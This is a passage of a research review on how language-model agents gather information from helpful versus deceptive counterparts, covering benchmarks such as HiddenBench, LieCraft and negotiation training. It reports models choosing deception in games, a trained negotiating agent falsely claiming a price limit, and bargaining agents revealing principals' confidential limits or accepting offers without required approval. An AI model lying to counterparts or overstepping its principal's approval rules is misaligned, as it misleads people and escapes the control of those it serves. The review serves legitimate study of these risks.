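*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted this design for language models. In one of its tasks, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels. East Town, reachable through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails but not its driveway. All four agents know these facts, which make North Hill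 look like the worst choice.

Each agent knows one more fact. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. These facts seem unimportant separately, but together they suggest that neither the bridge nor the tunnel is safe, so North Hill is the right choice.

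Li and colleagues' benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. The researchers designed three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own, before any discussion, and 57 of the 200 candidates passed.

Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups that had to pool the facts through discussion did so only 30.1% of the time. The way the tasks were selected guaranteed that GPT-4.1 agents would do badly before discussion, but it didn't guarantee that discussion would help so little. Larger groups did worse, and a model's accuracy with all the facts didn't reliably predict its accuracy in a group.

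People have the same difficulty, but less severely. On the three tasks that the researchers designed themselves, they compared human groups with groups of GPT-4.1 agents:

| Correct decisions | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With only their own facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| With only their own facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

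Discussion closed just over half of the gap for people and just under a third for GPT-4.1. The model reasoned better than people when it had all the facts, but it was worse at getting them into the discussion. Li and colleagues found that agents could combine facts once someone mentioned them. They mostly failed to consider what the others might know, and settled early on the choice that the shared facts supported.

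In VagueBench, a fixed rule keeps the user from volunteering information, so the assistant has to ask for it. In HiddenBench, better questions would help, but each agent could also solve the problem by volunteering everything it knows, however trivial it seems. A simple set of rules for structuring the discussion substantially improved the results, so these models can share information better than they do without such rules.

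### Patients who hold back

A counterpart may also know which fact matters and still be reluctant to mention it. In MedConceal, a benchmark from April 2026, patients withhold their fears until a clinician draws them out skilfully. A patient who worries that a lump is cancer wants the right treatment as much as the clinician does, but may find that worry frightening or embarrassing to mention.

VagueBench's rules don't fit a reluctant patient, because they release a fact in response to any question that matches it, however blunt. A simulator for such patients also has to decide whether the clinician has earned an answer. This is harder to judge than whether a question concerns budgets or luggage, and people could reasonably disagree about it.

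### Questions that carry no risk

An assistant in VagueBench or OR-Clarify can trust every answer it gets, except when the simulator makes a mistake. AskBench is a partial exception because it has a second set of 400 questions in which the user confidently states something false, and the assistant must correct it before answering. In one example, a user says that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating the release of insulin, and asks why it rarely causes low blood sugar. The assistant points out that metformin doesn't work that way, and the user immediately agrees.

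Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected every false claim in 74.9% of these conversations, and the untrained Qwen model did so in 18.8%. A version of Qwen trained on such cases reached 89.4%, but it asked needless questions in 46.3% of conversations. But these users make honest mistakes, which the assistant can catch from general knowledge. It couldn't use general knowledge to check a seller's claim to have another customer, and the seller would have no reason to withdraw it.

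Questions in these benchmarks also reveal nothing that the counterpart would use against the assistant. In a negotiation, a seller can raise the price after a buyer asks about delivery, and a werewolf who asks the seer whom she investigated may draw suspicion. Even a counterpart that can't lie may try to avoid answering, as the Holders did in AIDG's free conversations. The traveller has no use for what the assistant's questions reveal, so asking one takes only a turn and a little of her patience.

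## The same task with a helpful and with a hostile counterpart

A flight request and a game of Werewolf differ in rules, length, number of speakers and the counterpart's motive. If an agent does well at one and badly at the other, motive is only one possible reason. A few researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of motive by keeping the task nearly the same and changing whether the counterpart helps.

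### A picture game with two kinds of answerer

In GuessWhat?!, two players look at the same picture, but only one knows which object is the secret. The other asks yes/no questions and then picks the secret from a list of the objects in the picture. The original game is cooperative, but *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue* (Sicilia, Healy and colleagues, 2022) adds answerers who try to lead the questioner to the wrong object. The questioner doesn't know which kind of answerer it has and must also guess this at the end.

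The researchers paid people to deceive an automated questioner that had learned only from cooperative games. The questioner found the object in 19% of 3,746 dialogues. In an earlier study by Strub and colleagues, similar questioners found it 52.3% of the time when a cooperative program answered. Neither figure shows what current models can do, because these questioners were small, specialised neural networks. The comparison is imperfect, since people gave the deceptive answers and a program gave the cooperative ones.

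The deceivers used three main methods. Some gave the same answer to every question, which happened in 19% of the dialogues. Some worked out the true answer and gave the opposite. Others chose a different object and answered as if it were the secret.

Suppose the secret is a dining table, and the picture also shows an orange and some cups. A player who always gives the opposite answer says yes to both "Is it food?" and "Is it a cup?", which can't both be true. A player who pretends that the secret is the orange says yes and then no, which is consistent. Checking for contradictions would expose the first player but not the second. A questioner that knew it was facing the first player could find the table by reversing every answer.

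### When to suspect the answerer

Sicilia and colleagues also worked out how well a questioner could detect deceivers. Their proof uses two guessers, which are rules for turning a dialogue into a guess at the object. The questioner suspects the answerer whenever the two guessers disagree.

Suppose half of all answerers are deceivers. Each of the two guessers is wrong in 10% of honest games. In deceptive games, one is wrong 30% of the time and the other 90%. The guessers therefore disagree in at most 20% of honest games and at least 60% of deceptive ones. If the questioner suspects deception whenever they disagree, it wrongly suspects an honest answerer in at most 10% of all games and misses a deceiver in at most 20%, for a total error of at most 30%.

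In general, if p is the proportion of deceivers, the best detector's error is at most

p + E₁ − [p × D₂ − (1 − p) × H₂],

plus an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the number of games grows. E₁ is the first guesser's error over all games, while D₂ and H₂ are the second guesser's errors in deceptive and honest games. In the example, this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3.

The formula is much less useful if both guessers are the same, since it then simplifies to p + 2(1 − p)H, where H is the guesser's error in honest games. This is never less than p, the error rate of a questioner that trusts everyone. Deceivers who cause many mistakes may be easy to detect, as Sicilia and colleagues argue, but the questioner needs some sign of a mistake during the conversation, because it has to judge the answerer before it finds out whether it picked the right object.

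Their second result is that a questioner can concentrate on finding the object and doesn't need special questions to trap liars. They assume that a deceiver is effective, meaning that success against him depends little on how the questioner asks questions. Better questions then reduce errors mainly in honest games, which also lowers the upper limit on detection errors. Lowering this limit doesn't guarantee fewer detection errors, so the researchers tested the idea.

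### What practice against deceivers changed

A program learned to imitate the human deceivers, and questioners practised against a mixture of honest and deceptive programs, asking five questions per game. One questioner was rewarded for finding the object, another for judging the answerer correctly, and a third received the average of the two rewards.

As predicted, the questioner rewarded for finding objects also detected deceivers better than one that hadn't practised. The questioner rewarded only for detection became worse at finding objects than the one that hadn't practised. The combined reward gave results in between.

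Even after practice, the questioner rewarded for finding objects succeeded about 51% of the time with honest programs but only about 24% with deceptive ones. This comparison is the study's best evidence on the effect of motive, because the questioner and the number of questions were the same in both cases. The error rate with deceptive programs stayed near 75% whatever the questioner was rewarded for. Practice therefore helped questioners recognise deceptive programs but not get the truth from them.

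Memory helped the deceptive programs slightly. Questioners made errors 75.6% of the time against a program that could read the whole conversation, compared with at most 74.9% against one that saw only the current question. Strub and colleagues had found that cooperative answerers did just as well without the earlier conversation. This makes sense, since a deceptive answerer has to stay consistent with its earlier false answers, while a truthful one needs to know only the object.

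All these programs learned from people who were deceiving a questioner that never suspected them. A person who expected suspicion might answer truthfully until the most important question, and practicing against the simulated deceivers wouldn't prepare a questioner for that.

### A deceptive member in a group

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison, testing groups of language models with and without a deceptive member. The groups worked on HiddenBench, in which members must pool their separate facts. Most of the agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. One agent was the hub, whose messages everyone could read. In the deceptive condition, the software fixed the hub's answer to a wrong option and stopped it from reading the others' messages.

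A setting called β controlled how widely the other agents read. The software scored each source by its position in the group, raised the scores to the power 1/β and converted them to shares of the reader's attention. It then showed the reader messages from the largest share down until the shares added up to 90%. If the hub's score is twice another agent's, the hub gets 1,024 times as much attention when β is 0.1, but only 1.07 times as much when β is 10.

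In one task, a group must choose a refuge from a chemical spill. The hub truthfully reports that the cloud is drifting towards Pine Retreat, but recommends Maple Lodge. An agent that reads only the hub chooses Maple Lodge. When it also reads the others, it learns that the road to Maple Lodge has washed out and that Cedar Station has a working radio, so it correctly chooses Cedar Station.

Liu and colleagues also converted Werewolf into this format. Each villager holds one true alibi, and together the alibis identify the only werewolf, who sits at the hub and makes a false accusation. In the control games, the werewolf makes no such accusation.

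| Correct group decisions | Agents read mainly the hub (β = 0.1) | Agents read nearly everyone (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, 8 agents, deceiver | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| HiddenBench, 8 agents, no deceiver | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| Werewolf, 6 players, false accusation | 0% | 87% |
| Werewolf, 6 players, no false accusation | 71% | 91% |
| Werewolf, 16 players, false accusation | 0% | 58.5% |
| Werewolf, 16 players, no false accusation | 16% | 58.5% |

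In the smaller groups, the deceiver did great harm when agents read few messages besides the deceiver's, and almost none when they read everyone's. In the 16-player games, agents who read few messages did badly even without a false accusation, because they missed most of the alibis.

Wide reading isn't always better. When Liu and colleagues repeated the HiddenBench test with Llama-3.1-8B, reading nearly everyone raised accuracy from 2% to 27% when the hub was deceptive, but lowered it from 55% to 33% when it wasn't. They suggest that a weak model has trouble using so much text.

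They also tried limiting how much of the group's attention one agent could receive. With a deceiver present and β set to 0.1, the limit raised accuracy from 8.3% to 66.7% in the eight-agent HiddenBench groups and from 0% to 55% in six-player Werewolf. But when the Werewolf players already read nearly everyone, it lowered their accuracy from 87% to 48%.

These experiments test a counterpart's reliability more than its motive. The deceiver repeats a wrong answer and never adapts, so a sincere but stubborn member could do just as much damage. The Werewolf villagers can also trust every alibi, but in an ordinary game they would have to work out which claims were true.

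### One method in three games

Studies that apply one method to different games offer weaker evidence about motive. BEDA, the method Li and colleagues used in campsite bargaining, includes a small classifier that estimates what the counterpart knows. They also tested BEDA in a hostile game, in which a keeper tries to send a burglar to the wrong container, and in a cooperative game, Mutual Friends, in which two agents look for the one friend on both of their private lists.

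BEDA has the keeper mention facts that the keeper believes but the burglar probably doesn't know. The keeper's success rate rose for all seven models, by 5.0 percentage points (Llama 2 13B) to 20.6 points (GPT-4.1-nano). In Mutual Friends, BEDA selects facts that both agents probably know. Success rose for four of five models, by 1.6 to 30.4 points, and fell by 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

Li and colleagues also replaced the classifier's estimates with random ones. In Mutual Friends, this lowered the success rates of three of the five models by 15 to 36 points compared with using no estimates. In the burglar game, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 6.6. A wrong idea of what the other party knows may do more harm when agents cooperate, but the games also differ in length and in what the agents have to find out.

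Choosing which facts to share isn't hostile by itself, since a helpful partner should often tell someone a true fact that they don't know. The keeper misleads by choosing facts that favour the wrong container, and the language model may also add lies. In one example, the keeper says that nobody has touched a box for hours, although the burglar's friend opened it three hours earlier.

### Asking a friend and a seller about repairs

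The same answer can call for different next steps. In an invented example, a buyer asks what repairs a car has had, and the owner, a forgetful friend, mentions new brakes. The buyer then asks specifically about the gearbox, which is enough for the friend to remember that a garage rebuilt it in March and to find the invoice.

Suppose instead the person answering is a seller on commission who knows about the gearbox. He also mentions the brakes. When the buyer asks about the gearbox, he says it changes gear beautifully, which is true but doesn't answer the question. If the buyer presses him, he may lie and say it has never needed work. He has also learned from the questions that the buyer is worried about the gearbox, so he can prepare a reassuring story.

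Suppose 20% of similar cars have had a major gearbox repair. The friend would remember such a repair nine times out of ten when asked directly, while the seller would admit it three times out of ten. Neither would invent a repair. If the friend says no, the chance that there was a repair falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or about 2%. If the seller says no, it falls only to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.80), or about 15%.

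Asking the seller again probably won't help, because he isn't bound by a limit on lies like the one in the Rényi–Ulam game. The buyer would do better to pay an independent mechanic. If the mechanic detects nine out of ten such repairs and finds none here, the chance that there was one falls from 15% to just under 2%. Without an inspection, the buyer can ask for a warranty, offer less or walk away.

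The table compares the two settings more generally:

| | Cooperative withholding | Adversarial counterpart | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Wants the agent to succeed | Gains, at least in part, from the agent's ignorance or error | Definition |
| Truth of answers | True, apart from honest mistakes | May be true, false or misleading | Definition |
| Meaning of silence | The agent hasn't asked, or the counterpart doesn't realise that the fact matters | Possibly concealment, but also ordinary privacy | Argument |
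| Best next move | Ask about the missing fact most likely to change the decision | Check important claims with an independent source | Partly experiment |
| Cost of asking | Time and patience | Also reveals the agent's concerns and invites a misleading answer | Argument |
| Stopping rule | Stop when no missing fact is likely to change the decision | Stop when further answers wouldn't be credible enough to change it, then verify, limit the risk or leave | Argument |
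| Typical failure | Asking too little or deciding too soon | Believing a lie, rejecting a truth or giving away a secret | Experiment |
| Suitable score | Missing facts obtained, questions used and quality of the result | Outcome, accuracy of beliefs, false alarms and secrets revealed | Argument |

The typical failures have the strongest experimental support. Agents in OR-Clarify often stopped asking too soon, and the GuessWhat?! questioner usually picked the wrong object when people lied. Experiments only partly support the advice on next moves. Liu and colleagues showed that other sources can protect a group from a deceiver, but those sources were always truthful. The entries on silence, cost and stopping follow from the counterpart's incentives, and an agent would have to adjust them if it misjudged those incentives.

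### Between help and hostility

Many counterparts fall between helpful and hostile, such as the reluctant patients in MedConceal or a seller who won't lie but doesn't mention a defect. Someone who gives the same answer to every question may be deceptive or just bored, and the agent can't rely on the answers either way.

Colleagues who share a goal may also have to keep certain facts from one another. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents each. Each agent's instructions list facts it may tell everyone, facts it may share only in private messages, and secrets it must keep.

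In one scenario, agents representing a manager, human resources and finance plan layoffs. The manager needs the earliest legal date and must work out that human resources can supply it. Human resources should help, but mustn't reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave. No agent is told to deceive, although hints in the scenarios encourage agents to ask about one another's secrets. A colleague who refuses to answer may only be following the rules.

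YS and colleagues scored how well agents shared what they should, whether they asked the right colleague for missing information, and how often they broke the secrecy rules. Copies of one model played all the roles in each conversation. These are some of the results with basic instructions, for models from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Sharing (out of 1) | Asking (out of 1) | Serious privacy violations |
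|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 8.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.61 | 0.21 | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.15 | 9.2% |

Asking was the weakest skill for all six models, with scores between 0.13 and 0.32 across every set of instructions the researchers tried, perhaps partly because the instructions listed what each agent could share but left it to infer what to ask. Agents got most of their information in the first four rounds, then spent many more rounds on repetitive or unproductive talk.

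GPT-4o shared more and leaked less in a version where it analysed what each colleague knew and wanted before every turn. Its sharing score rose from 0.44 to 0.52, and its violations fell from 9.2% to 1.9%. GPT-5.2 wrote the scenarios, which people then reviewed, and also judged the conversations, so its criteria for proper disclosure may have influenced the scores.

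## Whether results in games carry over to other tasks

A company choosing a model to negotiate with its suppliers would want to know whether a good record in Werewolf or simulated sales predicts success at that job. Results don't always carry over even from one game to another. For example, Game Arena's best Werewolf player lost money at poker. Researchers have compared models' ranks in different tests, which provides the least direct evidence. They have also changed a game's story while keeping its rules, trained models on a game and tested them on other tasks, and had agents bargain for real people.

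### Ranks in 22 games

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 games, including hidden-role games, bargaining games, bluffing games, simple choice games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and games of shifting alliances. Each model played every role against the others, in 4,588 matches in total.

Models that did well in hidden-role games also tended to do well in alliance games (rank correlation 0.88), but the models ranked differently in the other kinds of game. In the bluffing games, Google's Gemma 3 4B came third and the much larger Gemma 3 27B came last. Rankings in the economic games were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.68 between random halves of the data, but He and colleagues found that noise couldn't explain all the differences.

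The weakest model overall, Qwen3-1.7B, ranked first in Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants try to smuggle goods past a sheriff and may offer a bribe. As sheriff, it inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe. GPT-5-mini inspected 20% of such bags and usually took the money. Taking the bribe earned it slightly more than inspecting, but let the smuggler gain even more. Merchants who offered bribes were smuggling 85% of the time, so inspecting nearly every such bag works well, whether or not the model understands why.

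The researchers also compared performance in the games with outside tests. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test general knowledge and reasoning. FANToM tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe, and PrivacyLens tests whether a model recognises when it shouldn't share private information. The table gives rank correlations across the ten models:

| Measure in the games | General knowledge | FANToM | PrivacyLens |
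|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in hidden-role games | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Keeping the secret word out of clues in Chameleon | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Keeping the secret location out of discussion in Spyfall | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Keeping secrets thus seems to correlate more with theory of mind and respect for privacy than with general knowledge, while winning correlates with general knowledge and theory of mind but hardly with respect for privacy. If this holds, a company that cares about confidentiality should judge a model by what it reveals during a game rather than by how often it wins.

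Ten models are too few to establish the pattern. A correlation of 0.85 across ten models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.96, and a correlation of 0.51 has an interval of about −0.18 to 0.86. The models also come from only three developers, so they are not ten independent cases.

The Chameleon measure has a further weakness, because it covers only the clues. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue, but in the discussion afterwards GPT-5-mini named it in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%, usually while explaining whom they suspected. A model can therefore get a perfect score for secrecy and still reveal the word to the chameleon. The prompt didn't warn players that the chameleon could read their messages, so some of these leaks may reflect a misunderstanding of the game.

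### The same rules with a different story

Olson and colleagues gave LieCraft, a hidden-role game, ten different stories. Five players carry out missions together. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to cooperate or defect, and defectors learn what everyone else chose. Each player then adds a card to a shared pile. The game shuffles and reveals the cards, and the group discusses who played what. A cooperator may have no good card to play, so a defector who plays a harmful one has an excuse. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotaging the mission if the cooperators don't identify any of them.

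In the fantasy story, the players are on a quest. In the hospital story, cooperators treat patients in a fair order and defectors secretly favour some patients. Most hidden-role games assign deceptive roles such as the werewolf, but here the models choose whether to deceive. The table shows how often they did. The first column of figures averages the published rates for 12 models from early 2025 or before, and the other columns give the rates for three of those models.

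| Story | All 12 models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 46% | 1% | 85% | 87% |
| Crime | 42% | 26% | 88% | 84% |
| Fantasy | 40% | 24% | 15% | 87% |
| Hospital | 27% | 0% | 64% | 71% |
| Policing | 25% | 0% | 88% | 78% |
| Parenting | 24% | 0% | 81% | 78% |
| Company takeover | 24% | 1% | 26% | 84% |
| Military | 22% | 2% | 14% | 80% |
| Energy supply | 17% | 0% | 5% | 78% |
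| Insurance | 14% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Each model played at least 30 games per story, with three missions in each, so chance can't explain the largest differences. Gemma 3 27B almost never chose deception as an insurer but chose it 88% of the time as a police officer. A developer who tested it only on the insurance story would have badly misjudged it. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose deception whatever the story. The crime story should be interpreted separately because it reverses the roles, so that cooperating means completing a criminal job and defecting means siding with undercover police.

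Olson and colleagues argue that an obvious game creates what game designers call a magic circle, within which ordinary rules of conduct don't apply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this idea, since it chose deception in 24% of fantasy missions but in at most 2% of missions in each realistic story except crime. However, both Gemma models and Llama 3.3 deceived less often in the fantasy than they did on average, and there was more deception in the finance story than in the fantasy. The details of a story seem to matter at least as much as whether it looks like a game.

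The researchers also removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests from several open models. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models chose deception much more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. Whether a model chooses deception therefore depends partly on safety training unrelated to LieCraft, which is some reason to think the choice reflects a broader disposition.

Olson and colleagues report how often deception succeeded for each model, but not for each story. Defectors did better than cooperators roughly 20% to 45% of the time, depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful, but if it played each story about equally often, more than nine in ten of its deceptions must have come from the fantasy and crime stories. Its success rate is therefore very weak evidence of how well it would deceive anyone in a hospital.

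Detection scores account for difficulty. If one of the other four players is a defector, a correct accusation scores 4, a false one −1.25, and no accusation 0.5. Accusing a player at random would average about 0.06 in that situation. The models averaged between roughly 1.1 and 1.7 over all situations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate. Models that were better at detecting defectors also tended to be better at deceiving, though this comparison again covers only 12 models.

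### Training on hidden-role games

A more direct test is to train a model on one game and see what else changes. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first rewarded small open models only for being on the winning side. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. A win or loss for the whole team was too crude a signal to show a model which of its messages were useful.

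The researchers then separately rewarded the model for correctly identifying hidden roles (reading) and for getting other players to vote as it intended (influence). When trained on reading, Qwen2.5-7B improved its accuracy at telling good from evil players in Avalon from about 55% to 78%.

Combining these rewards worked much better in full games. When one model controlled the whole village in nine-player Werewolf, its win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Against each of nine other models playing the werewolves, it won 72% to 96% of its games, and Kimi-K2.5 was the hardest to beat. Zhang and colleagues give no results for the untrained model against those nine opponents, so the gain from training is unknown there.

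These win rates warrant caution for two other reasons. Training rewarded events such as exiling a werewolf, which is most of what a village has to do to win, so winning is a less independent check than it appears. Copies of the trained model also played every role on the village side, so they may have recognised one another's style.

Skills learned in a game can be narrow. Zhang and colleagues trained a model only as Avalon's Assassin, who can win at the end by identifying Merlin. As the model improved, it said less and less, often agreeing briefly during the missions and discussions and relying on its final guess. That suits the Assassin but would work badly in tasks that require contributing to a discussion.

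He et al. tested more directly whether lessons from one game help in another, without changing the models' weights. A model played against itself, wrote a strategy guide based on those games, and read the guide before playing again. When the guide came from the same game, GPT-5-mini's Elo rating rose by an average of 51 points across Werewolf, Spyfall and Resistance, a relative of Avalon. Most of the gain came from Werewolf, where its win rate as a werewolf rose from 37% to 67%. When the guide came from the other two games, GPT-5-mini's rating fell by 13 points, which could be chance, and Qwen3-32B's fell by 45 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Written advice is a weaker intervention than training, but these results don't suggest that models can learn a general skill from one hidden-role game and use it in another.

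### Training on price negotiation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on Qwen3-30B. It bargained over 802 Amazon products with a seller based on the same model. Software prevented the seller from going below cost. The buyer's reward was its share of the surplus if the two agreed and 0 if they did not, and it received a penalty of 1 for offering more than its budget.

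The buyer first learned to make very low opening offers, and many negotiations collapsed. It then raised its openings and closed more deals. Later it lowered them again, but this time it kept the seller talking and still reached a deal about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested it on 128 new products, against a different model, and against sellers with hostile or manipulative instructions:

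| Seller | Untrained buyer's average reward | Trained buyer's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 0.41 |
| Begs for a higher price | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Insults and threatens | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Refuses nearly every offer | −0.37 | 0.12 |

The improvement carried over to every new seller, although the trained buyer earned much less from GPT-5.4 than from the seller it had practised on. The reported average reward of 0.41 may be too high, because Liu and colleagues give the same number for the buyer's average share in completed deals, and a quarter of the negotiations ended without a deal. If the share is right, the average reward should be about 0.31. The same correction would give a GPT-5.4 buyer about 0.17, so the trained buyer would still be well ahead.

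All these sellers were language models, and the task was always to agree on a price. People might walk away from a buyer that opens at $10 for a $70 bottle of cologne, as people walked away from Lewis and colleagues' agents.

Neither training study reports a measure of honesty, but Liu and colleagues' example of a cologne sale suggests what such a measure might show. The buyer had a budget of $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. As the buyer, the untrained model offered $56 on its second turn, truthfully called this its maximum, and paid it, which left it none of the surplus. The trained model paid $30 and got 79% of the surplus after falsely telling the seller "I can go no higher." In its private reasoning just before that message, it had noted that $35 was still within its budget.

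One pair of conversations can't show that training made the model lie more often. But the reward makes this likely, because it depended only on the price and the budget, and would have been higher if the seller believed a false limit. Zhang and colleagues went further in their influence training. In one task, they rewarded a player on the werewolf's side for getting the others to vote against an innocent player of its choice, and all five models got better at this.

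### Bargaining for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in a week-long classified marketplace for employees in the company's San Francisco office. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* dates the experiment to December 2025. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, the prices they expected and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agents, which then bargained in Slack without asking anyone to approve their offers.

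One question in Anthropic's pilots with employees was whether stronger models would have an advantage. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) reports that model quality affected prices, but users didn't notice the difference.

The finding on prices agrees with the simulated tournaments. In Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, for example, o3 took a much larger share of the surplus from a weaker model than from a copy of itself. Only the direction of the effect can be compared, not its size, because an office market for second-hand goods differs from a tournament in too many ways. Colleagues who will see each other the next day, for instance, may tell their agents to be fair, which strangers have less reason to do.

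Users fail to notice a worse price, which a tournament between models could not have shown because it has no users. This matters to anyone who planned to judge an agent by customer satisfaction, because someone who sells a bicycle for $60 may be happy if they never learn that a better agent would have got $75.

An agent that bargains for someone can also fail in ways that the price doesn't show. Liu therefore built SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a simulation in which the agent represents a person, called the principal. The principal sets the worst terms the agent may accept, says which offers need approval, and has private facts that the agent shouldn't reveal. A program determines the counterpart's offers. If the agent discloses its principal's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and doesn't improve on it.

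Liu first measured the effect of this mistake with a simple rule-based agent. It normally obtained 70% of the surplus available to a faithful agent, but none when Liu added only a sentence stating the principal's limit.

Across 17 open models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of duty, such as revealing a confidential fact or accepting an offer without the required approval. The breach rate ranged from 18% to 96% across models. Models with higher deal rates also tended to serve their principals better, so the deal rate was a reasonable way to rank models. But it couldn't show whether a particular deal was sound, which the person who has to honour it needs to know.

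These rates may not match those in real use. Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning before they replied, and the program punishes disclosure more harshly than current language models tend to. The harsher punishment, however, affects how much a disclosure hurts the principal more than how often models disclose. The worst model revealed its principal's limit in 80% of negotiations, and a human counterpart could easily take advantage of that.

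### What an invented setting leaves out

Researchers can use games to study lies without a real victim and to repeat a situation with one detail changed, as Olson and colleagues did with their stories. Such an experiment on real patients or borrowers would be unethical, and many successful lies would go unnoticed in ordinary records of business conversations.

Even if an experiment harms no one, a model trained in it could later harm the people who use it. Olson and colleagues left training out of LieCraft because it might make models better at deceiving. Zhang and colleagues trained models to influence votes, and they warn that the same ability could be used to exploit people's biases or mislead them. They suggest limiting rewards for influence with requirements for truthfulness and consent.

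The objection to generalizing from games is that their stakes are invented and their roles are often explicit. Losing points has no real consequences for a model, and a model playing a werewolf is told which side to take, which raises the earlier problem of lies told under instructions. LieCraft does not assign roles, but it still uses points. When Olson and colleagues multiplied every reward by ten, most models' choices changed little. This doesn't show that stakes are unimportant, because the most profitable choice stayed the same.

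Strategy guides for Werewolf, Avalon and Diplomacy are widely available online, so a model may play a convincing werewolf by drawing on advice it has read. It would have less to copy when reporting a failed task to its user. Fixed rules also help by specifying when the game ends and what counts as winning. He et al. point out that settling a disagreement or building trust over years has no such result to score.

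Researchers could test some of these doubts by training a model on Werewolf or price negotiation, then comparing its honesty on ordinary work with that of the original model. They could measure honesty with a benchmark such as AgentDecept, which checks an agent's reports against what it has observed. A third version, trained for as long on a game that doesn't reward deception, would show whether any change came from learning to deceive or just from further training.
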